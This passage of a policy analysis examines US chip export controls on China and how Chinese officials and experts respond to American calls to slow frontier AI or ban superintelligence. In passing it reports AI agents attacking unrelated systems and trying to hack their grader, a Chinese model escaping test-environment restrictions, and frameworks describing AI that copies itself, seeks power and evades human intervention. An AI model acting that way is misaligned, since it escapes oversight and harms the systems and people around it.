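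Meanwhile China is building its own supply. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China wants every layer of AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications (Chan (2026)). According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models, and companies have begun to train models on them.

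The controls probably strengthened this drive but did not start it. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. After 2022, Chinese technology companies, which had preferred to buy the best foreign chips, gained a commercial reason to share the state's goal. If Washington lifted the controls, those companies might go back to Nvidia.

### China's shortage of computing power

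The controls have coincided with a large gap in computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI tracks chips through customs and production records and counts them by location, so China's share presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

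Domestic production cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028, because Nvidia is growing faster. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's shortfall to the items that Washington controls. Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to reduce that ratio to 11 by 2028, but by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times now.

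The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei much further behind Nvidia than Epoch AI does. It claims that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure, since a hundredfold increase from even 1 per cent of Nvidia's present output would match that output.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that compares a chip's peak speed with that of an H100. This is over 100 times the threshold in the November rule, but only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

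### Leaks and legal sales

China would be much further behind if the controls worked as written. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. Grunewald concludes that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of what Chinese companies use.

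These estimates vary widely because people hide the activity, but trade records support them. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and other countries record where they send them. Nanos and his co-authors allow for this and still conclude, from the servers' average price, that many must contain AI chips.

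Smuggling would also complicate a ban. MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to register its large clusters of chips, and the owners of perhaps a third of China's computing power have spent years concealing how they got it. Beijing would have to persuade them to declare it, and American inspectors would have little idea whether the register was complete.

When Washington was considering whether to allow H200 sales, the Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million of the chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have legally reached mainland China since December 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had delivered more than 16 times as much computing power.

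Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's wish to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Official discouragement fits that explanation. But Chinese companies that could rent newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia had little reason to pay for a licensed H200, and after the H20 episode any buyer had to wonder whether Washington would stop the next shipment. The November rule may help distinguish between these causes. If H200 orders rise as rented chips become scarce, the companies wanted them all along. If orders stay low, Beijing is probably holding them back.

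### The narrow gap between models

The shortage of chips has not produced an equally large gap in what the best American and Chinese models can do. According to The Next Web's (2026) summary of an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, American models led Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major tests in May 2023. By March 2026, on a leaderboard where users compare anonymous answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's.

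The gap narrowed while the controls were tightening, but that doesn't show the controls failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. Smuggled and rented chips also helped to produce the models that exist. The leaderboard measures how well people like a model's answers, which is only loosely related to its ability to carry out long tasks, and American companies have released much stronger models since March.

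Companies also need computing power to run experiments and serve customers, so a country with few chips might build an excellent model and then struggle to offer it widely. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, though lower prices and weaker demand may explain some of that gap. The controls have probably limited how much AI China can run far more than how good its best models are. A ban would apply to the most capable systems, and there the controls have added months at best to the American lead, which is consistent with MIRI's 2025 estimate of a six-month lead.

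### Containment or bargaining

Chinese officials could draw two lessons from this record. One is that when Americans talk about security, they mean containment. The official reasons for the November rule include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation, but its text also states the aim of undermining Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models with American chips. That aim covers companies that make tutoring apps as well as those that supply the army. The Cairo Review argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links, and that no military contractor would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. The American answer is that an army can use a general-purpose model no matter who trained it.

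The Cairo Review also recounts that researchers worried about AI safety popularised the idea of governing AI by controlling computing power. They at first meant it to prevent misuse by anyone, but American officials then adopted it and aimed it at China. MIRI's draft relies on the same idea, though it limits FLOP where BIS limits TPP. A Chinese official who knows this history has reason to suspect the draft, whatever MIRI's motives, because the last time Americans proposed to restrict computing power for the sake of safety, the restrictions fell on China.

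The controls are also bargaining chips. Washington allowed H20 sales again after three months in exchange for a share of the revenue, which it is unlikely to have done if it believed the chip was a grave threat. Bessent openly called the restriction a negotiating tool. On the day of the November rule, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed acting against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The appeal by China's commerce ministry to the presidents' consensus suggests that Beijing, too, regards chip rules as part of a wider deal.

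Each lesson would damage an American offer to stop building superintelligence. If Beijing believes Washington wants to contain China, it will look for the clause that keeps China behind. If it thinks everything is negotiable, it may treat the warning of extinction as an opening bid, ask for chips in return, and expect the next president to reopen the deal. The bargaining lesson leaves more room for an agreement, because it implies that Washington can make concessions, but it also makes the agreement look less durable.

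The record supports both, for different chips. Since October 2022, neither president has let China buy Nvidia's best chip, through a trade war and a truce. Every reversal has involved chips of the second rank or lower. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the United States will negotiate the size of the gap but insist on keeping one. That makes a ban harder to agree on, because MIRI's two-member council is supposed to offer equal treatment.

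### The case for keeping the controls

Supporters of the controls can accept most of these facts and still defend the policy. China has far less computing power than it would have had without the controls, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that free sales of the H200 would help Chinese laboratories close the remaining gap. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Many members of Congress want tighter controls, and the House has passed a bill that would extend them to remote access. If it became law, a president could not undo it as easily as a BIS rule.

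They can also point out that the controls give Washington something to trade, and the events of 2025 show that such trades are possible. But Washington received access to minerals and a share of Nvidia's revenue, with no limits on Chinese AI, and part of that was the return of goods that China had withheld in retaliation. The two arguments also conflict. If the controls are essential to security, Washington cannot safely trade them away, and each time it does, Beijing has more reason to doubt that they were ever essential.

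The Cairo Review goes further, claiming that American policy has blocked progress on an international system for AI safety. This was plausible in mid-2025 but is too strong now, because the two governments have reached some modest agreements on AI with the controls in force.

This bargain may be less urgent than people in either capital suppose. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia until at least 2028, so lifting the controls should still be worth something to Beijing for several years. If China were about to make its own chips in quantity, Washington would have to trade the controls soon, before they lost their value. Smuggling is the more immediate threat to that value, because China will concede little for the legal right to buy chips it can already get.

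## How do Chinese officials and experts read American calls to slow down?

No American president has offered China a ban on superintelligence, so Beijing has never had to respond to such an offer. The closest test came in September 2026, when the heads of three leading American AI companies called for slower development and Chinese officials and commentators replied within days. The companies were not asking for a ban, and they could not commit their government to anything. But they made their call while the chip controls were in force, and the controls would probably also be in force if Washington offered a ban.

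### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, had begun using AI to build its successors. This recursive self-improvement had made progress much faster since about that summer, and he feared it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

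He borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a letter of July 2026. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it to ask Washington for tools to slow AI down if necessary, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Amodei turned the idea into a plan with three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
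- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety research before AI became critically capable. He expected coordinated pacing, under which companies would keep training models, to provide that time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI".

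Amodei wrote that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (Associated Press, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He also wanted action against distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, which American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing with their models.

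Amodei's views are compatible because a company that is further ahead can slow down for longer before it loses its lead. If American companies are six months of work ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies do not, the lead disappears in a year. A twelve-month lead would last two years. On this reasoning, chip controls give American companies more time in which to slow down. Amodei also wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while preserving their lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

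Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours. Sam Altman, who also backed the plan, had told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

### What the foreign ministry objected to

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance and served no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development.

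In the original Chinese, Guo was complaining that Americans described China as a danger, and he did not say whether companies should develop AI more slowly. A journalist had asked him about American AI companies' claims that China's AI threatened the United States, as the Shanghai outlet Yicai reported in *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026). Guo objected to people spreading *weixie xushi*, or "threat narratives". Many people took this as a rejection of the slowdown. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American organisation that studies technological competition with China, wrote in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that the ministry had dismissed Amodei's idea as fearmongering.

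China's commerce ministry may have responded more harshly. Stan quotes it as calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", but the Associated Press and Xinhua reports from that day mention only the foreign ministry. If the quotation is accurate, the commerce ministry attributed a private company's proposal to the American state.

The wording matters because Americans use China's expected refusal as a reason not to slow down themselves. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports hearing this argument often. Guo's reply only weakly supports the expectation that China would refuse, because he left Beijing free to accept slower development on terms that did not treat China as the threat.

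### How a request for restraint becomes containment

The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, was much more explicit. It called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The tabloid did not deny that AI could be dangerous, but argued that excluding China from innovation would increase the risk of losing control.

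On 14 September the paper interviewed Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai. He said that Washington's preoccupation with containing China risked pushing safety aside, and that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". In the same article, Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that the United States would be unable to constrain China's progress.

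By 16 September American politicians had rejected a moratorium, while American companies were calling for a slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites three experts who thought both groups wanted to preserve American hegemony. One of them, Ma, said that officials pursued this aim openly, while companies called for a slowdown to stop competitors from catching up. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought that talk of runaway AI gave companies a face-saving excuse for not yet having gained an overwhelming advantage from their huge investments. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute under the commerce ministry, blamed an American habit of assuming that other countries would behave as the United States would.

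Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. American companies are ahead in AI, but Chinese companies are catching up.
2. If everyone slows down, the leader stays ahead for longer.
3. The chip controls continue in the meantime, so China cannot use the extra time to get more American computing power.
4. Someone who cared only about keeping the lead would therefore make the same request as someone who feared losing control of AI.
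5. The wish to keep the lead is enough to explain the request, so China should treat it as containment.

The evidence that China is catching up is weaker than it looks. Qi cites a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, as does Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026), which adds that a country this close to the front does not typically agree to slow down. The figure is the 39-point difference in user ratings divided by the Chinese model's score. It means very little because the zero on this rating scale is arbitrary. JPMorgan, which Qi also cites, judged that Chinese models had come close to the American frontier over the summer but that the United States still led.

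The claim that a slowdown helps the leader is sound if you measure the lead in time. If both countries halve their speed, a Chinese company that is six months behind needs twelve months to reach the level American companies have today. Whether the leader gains overall depends on what would have happened without the slowdown. If American companies were about to extend their lead rapidly by using AI to build better AI, as Amodei feared, a slowdown would hurt them more than their rivals. It would protect the American position if Chinese companies were about to catch up, as the Global Times experts assumed.

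Even if the first four steps are right, the conclusion goes too far. A request that is equally likely under either motive should not have changed Beijing's opinion of American intentions. But the demand for chip controls is evidence of a wish to contain China, because a person with that aim would almost certainly make it, while a person worried only about runaway AI might not. If someone with a safety motive is half as likely to propose the whole package as someone who wants containment, a Chinese official who put the chance of a safety motive at 20 per cent should lower it to about 11. Amodei's essay could therefore have left Beijing more suspicious than if he had written nothing.

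The experts also treated the two motives as alternatives, though one person can fear both runaway AI and a Chinese lead. Amodei says he fears both, and someone who did would probably write a proposal like his. That is good reason to think he is sincere, but it does little to make the terms acceptable to China. Under them, China would develop AI more slowly and still be short of chips, whatever his motives.

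### Does the record fit the suspicion?

The request came from companies, and Trump, who openly wants American dominance, dismissed it within two days. If a coordinated slowdown were a good way to contain China, he would have had strong reason to support it. The simplest explanation is that he expected it to hurt the United States more than China. SCSP notes the apparent paradox that the American president and Beijing both opposed restraint.

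The Global Times had an answer to this, but that answer makes the theory very hard to disprove. If calling for a slowdown and refusing one both reveal a wish for hegemony, no American statement could count against the theory. Only conduct could, and Ma made a testable prediction when he told Qi that "no company will actually slow down". Some evidence supported him in September. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was reportedly preparing to raise $100 billion from a stock market listing and had signed enormous contracts for computing power. OpenAI had just released a new model.

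By the end of November, the companies' accounts suggested that Ma's prediction was wrong. Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had also slowed its internal development, "at a real competitive cost". If the American lead is still about six months, as MIRI estimated in 2025, Anthropic's delay used up nearly a quarter of it.

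The sacrifice was ambiguous, however. Anthropic wanted the time partly to clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. It also wanted to protect its model's weights from theft, which a company determined to stay ahead would want too. Nobody in Beijing could easily check how much training the company had postponed.

American policy gave the suspicious reading more support. In September Amodei asked Washington both to help slow AI down and to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Trump rejected the slowdown, and in November the Commerce Department restricted the rentals. The Megaspeed scandal explains the rule at least as well as Amodei's essay does. But any Chinese official who predicted in September that Washington would restrict the rentals without slowing AI down was right.

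Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the term for AI in general, advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators in his plan. He still wanted the United States to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls". He also called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. The best-known American advocate of slowing down therefore opposes a ban, and China's response to him is a poor guide to how it would respond to a proposal that bound both countries equally.

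Some of the distrust is unrelated to China's position, and Americans have voiced it too. Karpf, an American critic of technology companies, observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down, and asked whether the industry should police itself. David Sacks, who had helped to write the AI Action Plan, accused supporters of the slowdown of regulatory capture (shaping rules to protect one's own business). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, similarly told the Global Times that the leaders wanted to turn a temporary advantage into "lasting institutional barriers". Lifting the chip controls would not answer this objection. An offer from a government might, since a government has no shares to sell, but only if the companies had not visibly written its terms.

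### The Hong Kong forum

On 2 December several senior Chinese experts discussed the same question at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Two days earlier Amodei and Altman had published new essays about the pace of AI. The South China Morning Post reported the discussion, and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes that report in detail.

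Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He thought regulators should make AI trustworthy, not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another", as quoted by Faisal. But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or change their own goals. Superintelligence would almost certainly qualify, so Gao's position rules out a general slowdown more clearly than a ban. He would still find MIRI's draft hard to accept, because its computing limits also cover ordinary models.

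Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and recommended civil aviation as a model, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

The aviation comparison supports controls much like those Amodei proposed in November. Authorities must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground every aircraft of that type after an accident. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, and that an American safety body have the power to block dangerous advances. Gong also wanted to require companies to report incidents. He and Amodei disagree about the speed of AI research, but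 much less about whether a regulator should be able to stop a product.

The moderator, Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, came closest to dissenting. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. This is a serious problem for Gao, because a rule that restricts only systems that exceed their design may take effect too late if nobody can identify those systems beforehand. Scher and colleagues limit computation for much the same reason, since inspectors can measure it before training starts. Accounts of the forum do not mention Xue proposing such a limit or calling for a slowdown.

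The panel's arguments differed from those in the Global Times. Gong's remark about vested interests was aimed at powerful company heads, and the reported arguments against a slowdown were about the value of development and how best to regulate. The accounts do not mention hegemony or containment. The panellists also saw room for cooperation with Washington, starting with the channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments had announced in September. Perhaps they were being polite to an international audience. But if distrust of the United States were the main reason for Chinese reluctance, it should have been more prominent in a debate about two American essays, held two weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls. Gao's comments fit better with a simple wish for more AI.

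### What state media can show

The Global Times publishes in English for foreigners, and its journalists choose whom to quote. Ma, who appeared in both articles, is a telecoms analyst, and Li and Zhou specialise in trade. None of them speaks for the government or is known for work on AI safety. Their comments show which interpretation the editors wanted foreign readers to hear and the authorities were content to let them publish, but not whether Xi or his advisers believe it. A government might encourage such comments to improve its bargaining position before a summit, and Xi was due in Washington ten days after the first of them appeared.

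More authoritative sources leave doubts too. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that a November article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival, but that some readers may take this as the journal's own view. The article did not call for slowing down. In DigiChina's *Forum*, specialists discussing Xi's July speech on AI thought it unclear whether Chinese leaders mean the same thing by "loss of control" as safety researchers abroad do, and a tabloid's choice of experts cannot settle that question either.

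In the Global Times articles and the accounts of the Hong Kong forum, no Chinese expert endorses Amodei's plan as he wrote it. Perhaps none of them agreed with it. But a Chinese academic would take a considerable risk by publicly supporting a proposal that included tighter chip controls on China, so some may have agreed with half of it and kept quiet.

Outside observers describe a more varied discussion. In *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said that Chinese safety researchers were very concerned about loss of control and discussed it at a sophisticated level. He thought that Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of frontier models, though the two governments did not yet agree on basic matters such as which models to test. George Chen of The Asia Group, another advisory firm, emphasised Xi's independence, saying that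 China "does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate". In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Neither Chen's comment nor Su's rules out a slowdown that China had helped to design.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the small programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. On 13 September he published a personal blog post that soon went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates part of it. Liu expected AI to match or surpass him at his work within six months to a year. He kept going because he thought other companies would build the same systems even if he stopped, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". His reasoning is close to the American argument about China,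 and it suggests that some people inside Chinese laboratories might welcome a halt if they could trust everyone to observe it.

But Liu did not trust Anthropic to lead one. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he wanted it to be open and cheap for everyone. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, he compared Anthropic obtaining advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He worried about who would own the technology, and a ban would only partly address that. It would stop Anthropic from building superintelligence, but also restrict the training of the powerful open models he regards as the remedy.

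Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the source of a warning affects how Chinese officials receive it. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that they must see AI safety as a domestic priority, not a foreign demand. He compares it to climate change, which he thinks they came to take seriously after a turning point in the late 2000s. If he is right, Xue's doubts about whether companies can foresee what their models will do may carry more weight in Beijing than Amodei's, though both men are worried about the same thing.

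## Would China refuse a ban even if American policy changed?

Kyle Chan's comparison with climate change implies that Chinese officials will accept limits on AI only for their own reasons. Some of them fear losing control of AI, and were writing about the danger two years before Amodei's essay. But their economic plans, politics and expectations of the technology could still lead them to refuse a ban, even one proposed by an American government they trusted.

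### A fear that predates the American appeals

In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw an AI safety framework whose drafters could not rule out AI competing with humans for control. They described a possible future system that could obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In a 2025 version they added that this could start with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the new principle of "preventing loss of control" covered threats to human survival. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing has since released a framework warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

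In these frameworks, "loss of control" evidently means what it means to safety researchers abroad, though Xi may mean something broader by it. Some worrying examples also come from Chinese models. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's usual objection to the chip controls. He did not make either position conditional on the other.

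The plainest warning appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026), probably a pseudonym, begins with deepfakes, AI-driven attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan is more alarmed that frontier models already show signs of escaping human restraint, and warns that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

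According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The reference to human survival, though, is hard to read loosely. According to the same post, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

*Qiushi* put the article online at 9 a.m. Beijing time, hours before Washington issued its rule on rented chips, so the article was not a reply to the rule. On 27 November, after the rule and the Shenzhen meeting, the journal's website ran a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (*Qiushi* website, 2026). The editors kept the warning about human survival but left out a later part of the article, in which Qing Yuan complains about export controls.

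### The scholars behind the warnings

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that scholars help shape Chinese policy, which does not all come from Xi. In February 2025 several of the most prominent scholars launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

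*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the network back to a few worried scientists in the late 2010s. AI safety became a respectable subject in Beijing after prominent Chinese figures took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed an international statement on extinction risk. Foreign ideas therefore contributed to Chinese concern, but the American government's actions had little to do with it.

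The association has modest powers. It represents China abroad and advises the government, but in mid-2025 it showed few signs of testing models or supervising companies at home. Singer and colleagues believe that its experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

Some Chinese scientists signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The official press has also discussed superintelligence. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue on why the world is paying attention to the subject. In it, the paper's commentator interviews Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety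 and governance in Beijing.

On 29 April 2026 Zeng and Xue joined an event on Capitol Hill by video at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. They and two American colleagues, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, discussed the dangers of runaway AI and whether China and the United States could cooperate against them (Wong 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*). Their participation is better evidence of what Beijing permits than of its plans. Still, an adviser to the State Council would hardly have discussed runaway AI with an American senator if the authorities thought the whole subject was an American trick.

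### Warnings without a halt

Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Near the end of the speech, published in full in Chinese as *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve. An American who wants a ban would instead conclude from rapid progress that AI development should stop until people can control it.

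Qing Yuan wants governments to draw safety "red lines" but also to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. A red line could in principle forbid superintelligence, but the article does not specify where to draw any of them. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan would start with cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. At that pace, an agreement on frontier training would be many years away.

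A commentator on the journal's website had rejected a halt more directly in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), accepts that the risk is real and retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because it has no other goal. But Zhong argues that the answer is "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI, and that countries should speed up governance while development continues.

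Zhong also blames the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety. This complaint is very different from the Global Times' charge of containment. A government that thinks Washington is too lax should welcome an American offer of strict limits on both countries.

Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed four rules for AI on 20 November. Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) reports them from a conference on large models:

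- AI may make its own plans but may not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- AI may improve itself but may not approve its own evolution.
- AI may use resources but may not set up a cycle of expansion by itself.
- AI may use tools but may not widen its own permissions.

Fang thinks an AI could be dangerous without being conscious. If its goal counts for more than its constraints, it may treat human intervention as an obstacle and evade it. American safety researchers argue much the same. But Fang's second rule would allow recursive self-improvement as long as a person approved each step, while MIRI's draft would prohibit or supervise the research behind it. The two approaches would be more similar if the person approving each step were an official ordered to refuse, but Fang did not propose that.

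### AI in the growth plans

China's leaders had economic reasons to want AI long before Washington restricted chips. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places their approach in a longer history of China treating science as a primary engine of development and state-building. Xi called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" in his July speech. His government has written AI into the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 and aims to spread it through the rest of the economy with its "AI Plus" programme.

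The Global Times journalists Chen and Gu (2026) report in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* that more than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers use AI and that over 600 million people use generative AI. They value the core AI industries at more than a trillion yuan, about $139 billion. That is less than one per cent of the Chinese economy, so officials must be counting mainly on what AI will do for the rest of it.

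Much of this growth would be compatible with a ban on superintelligence. Chen and Gu describe factories that use AI to inspect products and hospitals that use it to write medical records, and MIRI's draft permits specialised work of that kind. But Moonshot could almost certainly not train a successor to its Kimi K3 model under the draft's computing limits. Kimi K3, which Chen and Gu celebrate as the largest open model in the world, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, whose training used three times the computation that the draft allows.

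China therefore has a stronger economic objection to how a ban would be enforced than to the ban itself. A higher limit on computation would hurt China's economy less, but it would also leave less room for error in estimating what a given amount of computation can produce.

American policy does have some influence on the demand for growth. In *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势*, an essay in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei (2026) acknowledges that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, but thinks outside pressure often stimulates innovation. Yang also lists five Chinese advantages: electricity, a complete industrial base, varied places to use AI, plentiful data, and a state that can concentrate resources. China would still have all five if Washington lifted the chip controls, and so would have good reason to keep building AI.

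### The Party's nearer fears

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own essay on AI. He identified six principal risks, including one to the security of the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He did not mention human extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). His first concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability, and his second was cyberattacks that would expose sensitive data.

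Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concludes that the Party worries above all about losing political control. Chen's essay supports this only moderately, because any head of an intelligence service would probably emphasise subversion and hacking. The regulator's frameworks, which come from another part of the state, do cover runaway AI. But a security minister would strongly influence any decision about letting foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

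Chen's priorities do not rule out support for a ban, because a ruling party that fears losing control of the country should also fear a superintelligence that nobody can control. But those priorities make verification much harder to accept, since MIRI's draft would let American officials into sensitive Chinese organisations. Friendlier American rhetoric would do little to make the Ministry of State Security comfortable with that access, and the ministry would probably dislike inspectors from a neutral country too.

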